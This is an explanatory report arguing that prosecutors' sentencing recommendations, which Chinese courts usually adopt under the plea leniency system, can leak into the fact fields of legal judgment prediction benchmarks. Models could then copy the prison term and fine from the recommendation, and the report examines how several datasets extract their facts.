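# Prosecutors' sentencing recommendations as a source of leakage in legal judgment prediction benchmarks

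## What judgment prediction benchmarks ask of a model

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. In the criminal version, which dominates Chinese research, a model receives an account of what the defendant did and predicts up to four things: the law articles that apply, the charge, the prison term and the fine. A benchmark is a fixed collection of decided court cases. Each record pairs a description of the case, here called the fact field, with the court's decision, and the score measures how closely the model's output matches that decision.

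*A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces judgment prediction to the 1950s, when researchers ran regressions on 26 factual elements to predict how the US Supreme Court would rule in right-to-counsel cases. They fitted the model on 14 cases and tested it on another 14. CAIL2018, a widely used Chinese benchmark, contains 2,676,075 criminal cases, and the possible answers include 183 law articles and 202 charges (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018, *CAIL2018*). Researchers hope that systems trained on such data will help lawyers analyse cases and will give cheap advice to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

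### Why the sentence is harder than the charge

In their 2022 survey *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Feng, Li and Ng rank predicting the prison term as the hardest of six versions of the task. Predicting a charge means choosing from a list, and the case description usually includes the act that determines the choice, such as the violence that distinguishes robbery from theft. Predicting a prison term is harder because the model must produce a quantity that depends on several interacting rules. When a defendant has committed several crimes, the total must be longer than the longest single term but shorter than the sum of the terms, and surrendering to the police may reduce it further.

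The first results on CAIL2018 partly fit this ranking. Xiao and colleagues tested three conventional text classifiers, which got the charge right in 94.0 to 97.6 per cent of test cases and the prison term in 74.6 to 78.2 per cent. But ten charges cover 79 per cent of the cases, so a classifier can score well on charges overall while failing on most of the rare ones. When Xiao and colleagues gave every charge equal weight, the classifiers found between 21 and 56 per cent of the cases belonging to a charge. The corresponding figures for prison terms were similar, at 25 to 46 per cent. Prison-term accuracy also depends on what counts as correct, since researchers typically sort terms into bands and ask only for the right band. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (Jin, Zheng and Guo, 2025) still describes sentencing as one of the hardest parts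 of the field.

Fines have had less attention. Feng and colleagues note that CAIL2018 records fines but leave them out of their six tasks. Fines are probably hard to predict for a legal reason as well as a technical one. 彭's study of how China's sentencing guidelines work in theft cases, *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, found that the guidelines give judges too little direction on fines. Where the rules leave the amount open, a model cannot determine it from the facts alone.

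### From the facts to the sentence

A judgment prediction benchmark is supposed to test legal reasoning. According to Feng and colleagues, judges in mainland China first decide the charge and the applicable article, using the facts that bear on guilt, and then set the penalty, using the facts that bear on its severity. The article sets a statutory range. Within that range, according to Jin and colleagues, the judge picks a starting point, raises it to a baseline sentence according to the seriousness of the offence, and then adjusts the baseline for aggravating and mitigating factors.

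Jin and colleagues turn these stages into an equation for cases of intentional bodily harm. In slightly condensed notation it reads:

term = S[ (a + increases) × ∏(1 + pᵢzᵢ) × (1 + Σqⱼvⱼ + η) + ε ]

Here *a* is the starting point, and the increases depend on the number of victims and how badly the defendant hurt them. The *z* terms are the circumstances that the guidelines apply first, each multiplying the result by its own factor. The *v* terms are the remaining circumstances, whose percentages the judge adds together before multiplying. The algorithm estimates the unknown weights *p* and *q* from past cases. The symbol η stands for influences missing from the list and ε for random variation. The function *S* replaces any result outside the statutory range with the nearest limit.

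Theft is a convenient example because it is common. *财产损害与盗窃罪认定* (付, 2025), an article on property loss in the law of theft, reports that Chinese prosecutors charged 193,270 people with theft in 2024, making it the second most prosecuted crime after dangerous driving. Suppose a man named Zhang walks into an unlocked office and takes a laptop and cash worth 8,000 yuan in total. After his arrest, he confesses and returns everything. He has one previous conviction for theft.

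Zhang took the property by stealth and without violence, so the charge is theft, under Article 264 of the Criminal Law. In *论盗窃罪数额犯的未遂* (an article on attempted theft), 黎 quotes the range for a "relatively large" amount as up to three years' imprisonment, short-term detention or supervision in the community, with a fine either in addition or alone. Larger amounts carry heavier ranges. If 8,000 yuan counts as relatively large, the judge might start at eight months and add four for the value of the goods, for a baseline of twelve. Suppose the confession takes off 20 per cent, the return of the property takes off 10 and the earlier conviction adds 10. Together they reduce the baseline by 20 per cent, to 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 months, which the judge rounds to ten before adding a fine of 5,000 yuan. These amounts and percentages are invented, but Chinese judges follow the steps in this order.

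In practice, judges follow the scheme less evenly. In the theft cases that 彭 studied, the value of the stolen goods dominated the outcome, and mitigating factors changed prison terms less than aggravating factors did. A model therefore has to learn how judges apply the rules as well as the rules themselves. It also has to get the early steps right, because choosing the wrong article leads to the wrong sentencing range. If the model worked out a correct prison term from the facts, that term is evidence that it got each step right.

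### The parts of a judgment

Benchmark builders take both the facts and the answers from the court's written judgment. Chinese criminal judgments follow a standard order, and stock phrases mark most of the transitions between sections.

| Part | Typical opening phrase | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | None | Court, case number, prosecuting office, defendant's details |
| Prosecution's allegations | 公诉机关指控 ("the prosecution alleges") | The prosecution's account of the crime, the charge and sometimes the punishment it requests |
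| Defence | 被告人辩称 ("the defendant argues") | The defendant's and defence lawyer's response |
| Facts found by the court | 经审理查明 ("the court found at trial") | The events that the court accepts as proved, often with the evidence |
| Court's reasoning | 本院认为 ("this court holds") | Why the charge applies and which factors aggravate or mitigate |
| Disposition | 判决如下 ("the judgment is as follows") | The conviction, prison term and fine |

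The regular layout makes benchmarks with millions of cases possible. *CAIL2018* uses the fact part as the input and extracts the answers from the result with search patterns. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), which describes the competition held on the dataset, also says that the standard format makes extraction easy.

The fact field has to exclude the court's reasoning, which explicitly discusses the outcome the model must predict. The earlier parts of the judgment are not all facts in the same sense, though they look safer to include. Cui and colleagues define the facts as the admissible facts that the judge summarises from the evidence. The prosecution's allegations are one party's account of events, and a request for a particular punishment does not describe events.

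### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage occurs when a model's input contains information that gives away the answer and that the task was meant to withhold. It is common in applied machine learning. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. One kind of leakage in their classification is the use of a feature that the model should not have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. That information would not exist yet for a new patient, and a patient already on the drugs would already have the diagnosis.

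Kapoor and Narayanan add that whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem, and that deciding takes knowledge of the field. Judgment prediction has no single agreed rule for this. The 2022 survey by Feng and colleagues defines the task as prediction from the facts and possibly other material, such as the parties' arguments and claims. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the looser phrase "available case information". A prosecutor's request would fit that phrase, but it does not fit a benchmark that presents its input as the facts of the case and its score as a measure of how well a model predicts the sentence from those facts.

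A shortcut is a cue that lets a model get the right answer without doing what the task is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. For example, an image classifier may identify cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Shortcut learning is something a model does with data, whereas leakage is a property of the data that a model can in principle ignore.

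An ordinary test set will not show which has happened. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would pass a test drawn from the same collection. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, they found that the network had learned position.

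Zhang's case shows how the same thing could happen with a sentence. The following benchmark record is invented.

| Field | Content of the constructed record |
|---|---|
| Fact field | On the evening of 6 March the defendant Zhang entered an unlocked office and took a laptop and cash worth 8,000 yuan in all. After his arrest Zhang confessed and returned the property. Zhang has an earlier conviction for theft. The prosecution recommends ten months' imprisonment and a fine of 5,000 yuan. |
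| Answer: law article | Criminal Law, Article 264 |
| Answer: charge | Theft |
| Answer: prison term | Ten months |
| Answer: fine | 5,000 yuan |

The last sentence of the fact field is a sentencing recommendation, the punishment that the prosecution asks the court to impose. A program that finds the word "recommends" and copies the two figures after it gets the prison term and the fine exactly right, without using the value of the laptop, the confession or Article 264. The charge still has to be inferred from the story, so in this record the leak affects the two outputs that are hardest to predict without it. Copying can even score higher than sound legal reasoning, because a model that worked through the stages and rounded 9.6 months down to nine would miss the exact answer.

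### The older criticism of predicting from judgments

Before anyone looked at sentencing recommendations in particular, researchers had objected to "predicting" decisions from texts written after those decisions. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, argued that researchers must understand their legal data before they can say which task a model performs on it. Medvedeva and McBride then reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Citing that review, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) report in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that only 12 of the papers (7 per cent) actually predicted them. Kapoor and colleagues identified the fault as leakage, because the text of a final judgment includes the verdict the model is supposed to predict.

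The builders of CAIL2018 separate the facts of a case from its result, so that charge is too strong for such a benchmark when put that way. A subtler version does apply, because a judge who writes up the facts already knows the outcome and may choose and phrase them to support it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) restate this objection in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, their work on UK employment tribunals. They also describe an earlier experiment in which models performed worse when Medvedeva and colleagues trained them on documents written before judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Watson and colleagues caution against blaming the whole fall on leakage, since those documents may also lack relevant information.

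The same ambiguity affects a more recent comparison. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark centred on a step that most datasets skip, in which the court works out from the evidence what happened. Models that had to predict judgments from the evidence alone were significantly less accurate than models that received the court's facts. Having a model predict the facts first recovered 38.5 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. The court's facts evidently help a model a lot, but part of that help is legitimate, because the judge has already done the work of establishing what happened.

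These objections have not changed the usual set-up much. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) observes that studies still typically predict the final outcome of completed cases. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a position paper that shares its main title with their survey, Feng, Li and Ng (2026) complain that most research focuses on improving scores on standard datasets.

The usual remedy for leakage is to let a model use only what was available before the court decided. A sentencing recommendation passes that test, because the prosecution makes it before the judge passes sentence. Courts also take recommendations into account, so the link to the outcome is not an accident of data collection. The objection to leaving a recommendation in the fact field is that a model can use the prosecutor's answer in place of the reasoning the benchmark is supposed to measure. How much this distorts the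 results depends on how often the court's sentence matches the recommendation.

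## Why the prosecution's recommendation usually matches the sentence

In most Chinese criminal cases, the prosecutor and the defendant agree on a punishment before trial, and the judge needs a good reason to impose a different one. These agreements are part of the plea leniency system, in which a defendant who admits guilt and accepts punishment usually receives a lighter sentence. According to China Daily's *New system that offers more lenient sentences boosts judicial efficiency* (2020), China's central leadership proposed the system in July 2016. Some cities tried it first, and a revision of the Criminal Procedure Law extended it nationwide in October 2018.

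### From admission to judgment

China's highest court, its highest prosecuting body (the Supreme People's Procuratorate) and three ministries set out the detailed procedure in the *Guiding Opinions on the Application of the Plea Leniency System* (2019). Defendants can use the system in any criminal case, however serious. Zhang, the invented office thief, would go through it as follows.

Zhang first has to admit guilt, which means confessing truthfully and not disputing the alleged facts, though he may still contest details. He also has to accept punishment. During the police investigation, a general willingness to do so is enough, but once the case reaches the prosecutor, he must agree to the specific sentence the prosecutor proposes. Before proposing it, the prosecutor has to hear Zhang and his lawyer and should try to reach agreement with them.

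Suppose the prosecutor proposes ten months' imprisonment and a fine of 5,000 yuan. Zhang signs a statement that records his confession and his consent to the sentence and the trial procedure. His lawyer, or a duty lawyer if he has none, must be present and sign as well.

The prosecutor then sends the court an indictment, the signed statement and the sentencing recommendation, which may be a separate document or part of the indictment. The recommendation has to cover the main punishment, any additional punishment such as a fine, and whether to suspend the prison term.

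At trial the judge must check that Zhang pleaded voluntarily and review the recommendation. These checks can be quick. If the likely sentence is three years or less, the court may use a fast-track procedure in which a single judge usually skips the examination of evidence and the oral argument, then announces the sentence at the hearing. Courts may schedule these hearings in batches. Between January 2019 and August 2020, 27.6 per cent of plea leniency cases went through the fast track and another 49.4 per cent through a summary procedure, according to the Procuratorate's report to the national legislature (2020).

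### The duty to adopt

The rule that ties the judgment to the recommendation is Article 201 of the 2018 Criminal Procedure Law. Sun Changyong (2024), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, quotes it in full in *论废止认罪认罚案件量刑建议的“一般应当采纳”条款*, an article calling for its repeal. In plea leniency cases, courts "should generally adopt" the charge and the sentence that the prosecution proposes, with five exceptions:

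- the defendant's conduct is not a crime, or the defendant should not bear criminal responsibility for it;
- the defendant pleaded against their will;
- the defendant denies the alleged facts;
- the court finds a different offence from the one charged;
- some other circumstance could prevent a fair trial.

A judge whose only objection is that the recommended sentence is too long or too short has to use the article's second paragraph. Under that paragraph, the prosecution may revise its recommendation if the judge finds it "clearly inappropriate" or the defence objects to it. If the prosecution refuses, or the revised version is still clearly inappropriate, the court sets its own sentence. The Guiding Opinions require the court to notify the prosecution, and a court that rejects a recommendation must give its reasons.

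This threshold probably turns many near misses into exact matches. Zhang's baseline and adjustments came to 9.6 months. A judge who would have rounded down to nine can hardly call a recommendation of ten clearly inappropriate, so the sentence will probably be ten months. Small disagreements between judges and prosecutors, which might otherwise have moved sentences a month or two above or below the recommendation, therefore don't affect the outcome.

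Courts and prosecutors disagree about how far the duty goes. Sun recounts that a leading prosecutor described the rule as handing over part of the judge's discretion. In 2021 the Procuratorate instructed local offices that they should generally challenge a judgment if the court had departed from the recommendation without first inviting a revision. The Supreme People's Court, however, said in its commentary on a gambling case that a judge who has heard both sides on the sentence may depart from the recommendation without first inviting a revision. Sun agrees with the court and notes that the Guiding Opinions already use softer wording, which says courts should adopt a recommendation if the facts are clear, the charge is right and the proposed sentence is appropriate. Even on that reading, a judge who departs from a recommendation has more work to do and may face a challenge from the prosecution.

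### One number or a range

Under the Guiding Opinions, prosecutors should generally make determinate recommendations, which specify one exact punishment. They may recommend a range instead for new or uncommon offences and for serious cases with complicated sentencing factors. When they recommend a fine, they should propose a definite amount.

The preference for exact recommendations over ranges makes it much easier for a model to copy the answer. "Ten months and a fine of 5,000 yuan" contains both the term and the fine. If the recommendation is "six to twelve months", the model still has to use the facts, or guess, to choose among seven whole-month terms.

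The share of recommendations that were determinate rose from 27.3 per cent at the start of 2019 to 76 per cent by August 2020, according to the Procuratorate's 2020 report. It had reached 97.2 per cent by 2023, according to figures that Sun cites.

### What the official figures count

Nearly all the national statistics come from the Procuratorate, but they are scattered across several publications. Xinhua's *More criminal defendants in China shown leniency* (2020) covers most of 2020. Xu Quanzhi's *認罪認罰案件檢察機關量刑建議精准化之路徑探要* (2024), an article on making recommendations more precise, collects later figures. The Procuratorate's newspaper, 检察日报 (2023), printed those for the first half of 2023. The newest are in the Procuratorate's work report (2026), which its head presented to the legislature in March.

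| Period | Under the system (%) | Determinate recommendations (%) | Adopted by courts (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 20.9 | 27.3 | – | Procuratorate's 2020 report |
| December 2019 | 83.1 | – | – | Procuratorate's 2020 report |
| January 2019 to August 2020 | 61.3 | 76 at the end | 87.7 | Procuratorate's 2020 report |
| January to October 2020 | 83.27 | – | 93.47 | Xinhua |
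| December 2021 | over 85 | – | – | Xu |
| 2022 | over 90 | over 90 | over 95 | Xu |
| January to March 2023 | 94 | 95 | 97 | Xu |
| January to June 2023 | over 90 | over 95 | 99 | 检察日报 |
| 2023 | – | 97.2 | 97.5 | Sun |
| 2025 | 84.8 | – | – | 2026 work report |

The first column mostly covers suspects at the prosecution stage, some of whom never reach a court. In the first half of 2023, prosecutors declined to prosecute 27.1 per cent of the people whose cases they decided, according to 检察日报. Benchmarks contain only judgments, so the share at the trial stage is more useful. Sun cites a senior Supreme Court judge as saying that this share rose from 80.1 to 88.2 per cent over about three years.

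The percentages in the adoption column do not separate exact matches from sentences that fall within a recommended range. Adopting a determinate recommendation should mean imposing the punishment it names, while adopting a range presumably means imposing any sentence within it. The adoption rate was therefore a poor guide to copying in 2019, because most recommendations at the start of that year did not name a single figure.

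If, by 2023, 97.2 per cent of recommendations were determinate and courts adopted 97.5 per cent of all recommendations, then at least 94.7 per cent were both determinate and adopted (97.2 + 97.5 − 100). This assumes that both percentages refer to the same set of recommendations.

Even this figure probably overstates how often the sentence matched the prosecutor's first recommendation. When the prosecution revises a recommendation at the judge's request and the court accepts the new version, officials may well count it as adopted. The rates are also imprecise because 检察日报 divides the number of people whose recommendations courts adopted in a period by the number of recommendations made in that period. A recommendation made in December and adopted in January therefore counts in one year's denominator and the next year's numerator. This may partly explain why the rate for the first half of 2023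 is higher than the rate for the whole year.

The 2026 work report gives no adoption rate, but it records that in October 2024 the Procuratorate scrapped its system of performance indicators and stopped ranking local offices by their statistics. Sun had described strict assessment of adoption rates as one reason prosecutors worked so hard to secure the court's agreement. With that pressure reduced, the 2023 figures may slightly overstate the adoption rate in judgments written since the change.

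### The drunk-driving study

*Bindingness or Determinacy* (Lin and Li, 2026) uses 32,916 judgments in drunk-driving cases to test two possible explanations for the high adoption rates. Recommendations might shape sentences because Article 201 makes them binding, or because they specify an exact punishment and so leave the judge little to decide.

Lin and Li found that judges adopted prosecutors' recommendations at extremely high rates both before and after the 2018 law created a duty to adopt them, and that adoption had little connection to the new rule. If the duty had made judges follow recommendations, adoption should have risen when it came into force.

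To test the effect of determinacy, or how precise a recommendation is, Lin and Li compared general recommendations, ranges and exact punishments. Their methods included analysis of variance, which compares averages across groups, and propensity score matching, which pairs cases with similar recorded characteristics to make the comparison fairer. They also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs tend to go in one direction. After controlling for other factors, they found that ranges affected sentences differently from general recommendations, and that exact punishments affected them differently from ranges. They conclude that the court's decision depends significantly on the recommendation's precision.

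The judgments in CAIL2018 are older than the rule. The finding about the period before 2018 suggests that prosecutors' recommendations could have predicted the sentence well in those cases too, although they were more likely to be ranges at that time.

However, drunk driving is an unusually easy offence to agree on. The normal penalty is one to six months of short-term detention plus a fine, so two officials who never spoke to each other would often choose the same term. Prosecutors may name an exact punishment when the outcome is most predictable, and matching cannot correct for this if the judgment does not record what made the outcome predictable.

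Lin and Li's explanation for their results is that prosecutors and courts have gradually come to agree on what a given type of case deserves, and that an exact recommendation then anchors the judge's decision.

### Anchoring in human judges

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested whether a sentencing demand anchors legal professionals even when it carries no information. Englich (2006) reviews this research in *Blind or Biased* and describes the experiments in detail.

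In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience all read the same file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Some then saw a prosecutor's demand for three months on probation, and others saw a demand for nine months. They were told explicitly that the number was random and did not reflect legal expertise. Participants first rated the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

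To make it clear that the prosecution's demand was arbitrary, the researchers had junior lawyers determine it themselves by throwing dice, which were loaded to give three or nine. Most of these participants (79 per cent) said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, yet those who threw the higher number again gave higher sentences.

Other experiments varied the source of the number. Experienced trial judges followed a demand from a first-year computer science student who played the prosecutor. Their sentences also moved towards the figure a journalist mentioned when asking whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, or than three years. Experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and more certain of their decisions. Defence lawyers also shifted their own proposals towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing.

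These experiments isolate the effect of the demand better than court records can, because the case file stays the same while the demand changes. But they do not explain why Chinese sentences match recommendations exactly, since anchoring pulls a sentence towards the demand without making the two equal. Sentences still ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation in the first shoplifting experiment, and from one month to twelve in the dice experiment. Later research summarised by Palo Alto University found somewhat weaker anchoring in criminal cases than in civil ones.

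American practice supports the same conclusion. Sun cites an analysis of 130 US federal cases from 2015 to 2019 in which doctors pleaded guilty to selling opioids illegally. The judges adopted the prosecutor's recommended sentence in only 42. American judges are presumably as prone to anchoring as anyone else, but no American statute requires them to adopt the recommendation as a general rule, so the near-universal matches in China need an explanation beyond anchoring.

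### Prosecutors who predict the judge

The recommendation also matches the sentence partly because judges influence what prosecutors recommend. Sun, who has studied the system in practice for more than five years, found real bargaining between prosecution and defence in only a few cases, where the suspect had a defence lawyer and the facts or evidence were problematic. Bargaining between prosecutor and judge was more common. The prosecutor would clear the proposed sentence with the trial judge before asking the suspect to sign. In such cases, the recommendation is already the judge's decision, and the judgment repeats it. Sun's article does not count these cases, so their share of the 97.5 per cent is unknown.

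A judge can also change the recommendation after the prosecutor files it. In fast-track cases, the prosecution may revise its proposal before or during the hearing. If the judgment mentions only the revised figure, a reader sees a perfect match and no sign of the earlier disagreement.

Prosecutors do not have to speak to a judge in order to anticipate one. Xie, Lyu and colleagues (2024), a group that includes prosecutors from Hangzhou, built a statistical model for this purpose in *Digitalization of Precise Sentencing Recommendations for Mediate Bribery in View of Revealed Preference Theory*. The offence, which involves an official who takes a bribe to use their influence over another official, is rare enough that prosecutors have little experience to draw on. The researchers collected 293 past outcomes and estimated how much weight judges had given to the size of the bribe and to the other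 circumstances. For bribes between 200,000 and 3 million yuan, the prison term in years comes out as:

term = 2.349 + 0.00000276 × amount × (1 + increases − reductions)

In the model, returning all the money counts as a reduction of about 41 per cent, and pleading guilty under the leniency system counts as one of about 18 per cent. For an official who accepted 1 million yuan, returned it all and pleaded guilty under that system, the part of the term that depends on the amount falls from 2.76 years to about 1.12, and the total is roughly three and a half years. A prosecutor who recommends that sentence is recommending what judges have tended to impose in similar cases.

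Much of the agreement between prosecutors and judges would probably exist even if neither influenced the other. The Guiding Opinions direct prosecutors to the relevant sentencing rules for their recommendations, and judges apply the same rules to the same file. Most cases also involve minor offences, which accounted for 85.2 per cent of the people whose cases prosecutors concluded in 2025, according to the Procuratorate's latest white paper (reported in 单, 2026). When terms are short, there are few plausible sentences to choose from, so two people following the same rules will often pick the same one.

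A model can predict the sentence by copying the recommendation, whichever of these causes explains the match. Depending on the case, the recommendation may be the prosecutor's own assessment, a figure the judge has already approved or, if prosecutors adopt tools like the one from Hangzhou, another model's prediction of the sentence.

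## How recommendations end up in the case facts

A sentencing recommendation gets into a benchmark's case facts when the program that splits the judgment starts copying too early. Most Chinese datasets start with judgments from China Judgments Online, the courts' official public repository. Dataset builders split each judgment using regular expressions (search patterns) that match the stock phrases between its parts. The text between two phrases becomes a field in the benchmark record.

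Hou and Zeng (2025) describe such a procedure in *ShiZhi*. To build a small language model that writes the court's reasoning from the facts, they needed pairs of facts and reasoning from judgments dated 1985 to 2021. They used patterns to find the facts after phrases such as "after identification", the reasoning after "the court holds that", and the decision after "in accordance with the law". They discarded judgments where the patterns failed to find the facts or the reasoning, which left more than 110,000 cases. "After identification" is presumably a literal translation of 经审理查明, the phrase that opens the court's own findings.

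### Where the fact field starts

A full-length judgment describes the crime twice, first in the prosecution's allegations and then in the court's findings. Suppose the judgment against Zhang, the office thief, does this. The table shows what two extraction rules would copy from it if both stopped at 本院认为, the phrase that opens the court's reasoning.

| Passage in Zhang's judgment (invented) | In the fact field if the rule starts at the allegations? | In the fact field if the rule starts at the court's findings? |
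|---|---|---|
| The prosecution alleges that Zhang took a laptop and cash. | Yes | No |
| It recommends ten months' imprisonment and a fine of 5,000 yuan. | Yes | No |
| Zhang raises no objection. | Yes | No |
| The court found at trial that Zhang took a laptop and cash. | Yes | Yes |
| This court holds that Zhang is guilty of theft. | No | No |

Both rules produce text that reads like a statement of facts, so a benchmark builder who skims a few records may not notice the difference.

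*MultiJustice* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict charges and prison terms when there are several defendants or charges. It uses the later starting point for its 20,000 cases, taking the facts from the section that begins "Upon trial, it was found" and leaving out the introduction before it. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,505 cases, and models must write a whole judgment from the facts, including the prison term and the fine. It gives "This court finds" and "It has been established through trial" as typical openings for the facts. If its patterns accept only openings like these, few of its fact fields should contain a recommendation, but the patterns may accept others.

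Even the later starting point does not guarantee that the recommendation is left out. One sample record in MultiJustice concerns a man who stole 2,140 yuan and received an eight-month sentence. After the description of the thefts, the fact field includes the statement that he signed a plea agreement in March 2020 and did not dispute the facts at trial. The field omits the term he agreed to, but a judge who records the signing among the findings could easily record the term too.

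The earlier starting point has a practical advantage in uncontested cases. The judge has little reason to state the facts twice, and may simply give the prosecution's version, note that the defendant does not object, and go on to the reasoning. A program that looks only for the court's findings will find nothing to copy from such a judgment. The builder can then discard the judgment, as Hou and Zeng did, or have the program copy the allegations instead.

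Either choice probably affects plea leniency cases most, because defendants in those cases have accepted the alleged facts. Discarding the judgments would leave such cases underrepresented, while using the allegations instead would include any punishment the prosecution requested in them. This is an inference from the layout of the judgments, since Hou and Zeng do not say what kinds of cases they lost.

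### What the builders report

CAIL2018, whose judgments predate the October 2018 reform, takes its input from the fact part of each judgment. Later researchers often use a subset, so "CAIL2018" can mean different collections in different papers. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combined two parts of the dataset, removed several types of case and sampled 82,138 of the rest. They selected cases by the punishment and by the number of charges and law articles. Selecting cases this way would not remove a recommendation from the text of a case they kept.

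Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, built a newer collection, JPO-Dataset, because they thought CAIL2018 might no longer reflect current cases and legal wording. They say they followed CAIL2018's general construction protocol and extracted "the fact section", but they do not specify the phrase at which it starts. They print two sample fact fields from injury cases, one opening with the prosecution's allegations and the other with what an investigation established. Neither contains a recommendation, but the first shows that the extracted text can start before the court's findings.

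Kang and colleagues also test their models on LawBench, a 2024 collection of Chinese legal tasks that includes prison-term prediction. The judgments in it cannot be newer than its release, but they could be much older.

*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes the prosecution's position in the input. The benchmark contains 3,462 judgments, of which 1,022 are criminal. The model receives the heading, a "Background" part and the findings of fact, and must write the court's reasoning and decision. The Background summarises the parties' claims, defences or charges. In a criminal case, the prosecution's allegations belong there, and so does its sentencing recommendation if the judgment states it alongside them.

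Hu and colleagues don't mention removing recommendations, and they print no criminal input, so it is unclear how many Background parts contain a recommendation. This matters because they score both the prison term and the fine. They also give each model the same three worked examples before the case it has to decide. If one of those examples is a criminal case whose sentence matches a stated recommendation, it would show the model that copying the recommendation gives the correct sentence.

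For the remaining dataset, *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged JuDGE with another body of judgments and extracted the fields again with their own regular expressions. The table shows what the builders report about each dataset.

| Dataset | Years of the judgments | Where the facts start | Filters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | Before the October 2018 reform | The "fact part" | In Chen's version: no death sentences, life terms or zero terms, and only one charge and one law article per case | Xiao and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
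| JuDGE | A 20-year span | Typically the court's findings | Facts of up to 1,000 characters; judgments of 1,000 to 3,000 characters with key legal elements present | Su and colleagues |
| MultiJustice | 1998 to 2021 | The court's findings | Complete first-instance criminal judgments | Wang and colleagues |
| AR-BENCH | JuDGE's span, plus another body of judgments | Examples show both openings | No duplicates; one defendant per case | Li and colleagues |
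| JPO-Dataset | 2024 to 2026 | Unspecified; samples show both openings | No duplicates, missing fields or badly truncated facts; one defendant per case | Kang and colleagues |
| ChJGBench | 2019 to 2024 | Input also includes the heading and Background | No duplicates or unclear sections; findings and reasoning of more than 100 characters each | Hu and colleagues |

None of the filters in the table removes recommendations, but a dataset may still be free of them if its rule for extracting the facts starts at the court's findings.

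Several of these teams took precautions against other kinds of leakage. Wang and colleagues masked any words in the facts that exactly matched the name of a charge. Kang and colleagues searched for near-duplicates between their training data and the older test sets, found 41 that matched CAIL2018 cases, and removed them. Chen and colleagues inspected the statutes, precedents and other material that their system could look up while deciding a case. A recommendation of ten months would get past all these precautions, because it is neither the name of a charge nor a duplicate, and it is in the case itself rather than in the material the system looks up.

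Human review might not catch a prosecutor's recommendation in the facts either. Su and colleagues had two law students or graduates check each judgment for JuDGE and kept only those that both considered usable. The reviewers checked the formatting, the court's reasoning, the legal references, the classification of the crime and the reasonableness of the sentence. A judgment whose facts included the prosecutor's request could meet all five criteria, because including it is not a flaw in a judgment.

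The length of the fact field is weak evidence of where extraction started, because a rule that begins at the allegations may copy the story twice. Chen and colleagues also test on a smaller dataset, CJO22, whose fact fields average 1,169.6 words, compared with 316.0 in their version of CAIL2018. The CJO22 cases may be more complicated, but the gap is large enough to justify reading some of the records.

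### A specimen from AR-BENCH

AR-BENCH tests whether a model can review a finished judgment. Given the facts, the court's reasoning and the decision, the model must detect any error in the judgment, classify it as an error in the charge, prison term or fine, and correct it. Li and colleagues created the errors by altering real judgments in six ways, and their appendix shows an example of each.

The example of a court that ignores sentencing factors is a money-laundering case. Its "Fact" text opens with the Yongxin County procuratorate's allegation that the defendant let another man use his bank account to collect illegal deposits from the public. Because the defendant surrendered voluntarily and had no earlier offences, the procuratorate recommends "fixed-term imprisonment of less than one year or criminal detention", together with a fine. The text ends with the defendant's guilty plea and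 his request for probation. The court sentenced him to six months.

This recommendation gives a range and names no amount for the fine, so a model could not copy the exact answer from it. It still reduces the possible terms, counted in whole months, from about sixty to about twelve. Detention lasts one to six months and imprisonment starts at six months, so the recommendation covers terms of roughly one to twelve months. The ordinary statutory range for money laundering, under Article 191 of the Criminal Law, extends to five years.

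Another example in the same appendix shows that the recommendation can be left out when the fact field starts later in the judgment. A woman had issued 27 false tax invoices, and the court sentenced her to one year. The fact field begins with what the court found at trial and contains no proposed punishment. The prosecution had recommended a sentence, though, since the court calls the recommendation "appropriate" in its reasoning, which Li and colleagues store in a separate field.

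The money-laundering record does not show that JuDGE has the same problem. Because Li and colleagues added other judgments and extracted the fields again, the case may come from outside JuDGE, or its fact field may start at a different point than in JuDGE. The two datasets do not contain identical text, since Su and colleagues limited facts to 1,000 characters and the longest fact field in AR-BENCH has 1,692.

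The recommendation could also help a model with AR-BENCH's own task. To create this type of error, Li and colleagues selected cases with mitigating factors in which the real sentence was in the lower half of the range. They replaced that sentence with a term between 90 and 100 per cent of the maximum and deleted the mitigating factors from the court's reasoning. If the maximum is five years, the new term is between 54 and 60 months. The altered judgment in the example imposes four years and seven months (55 months).

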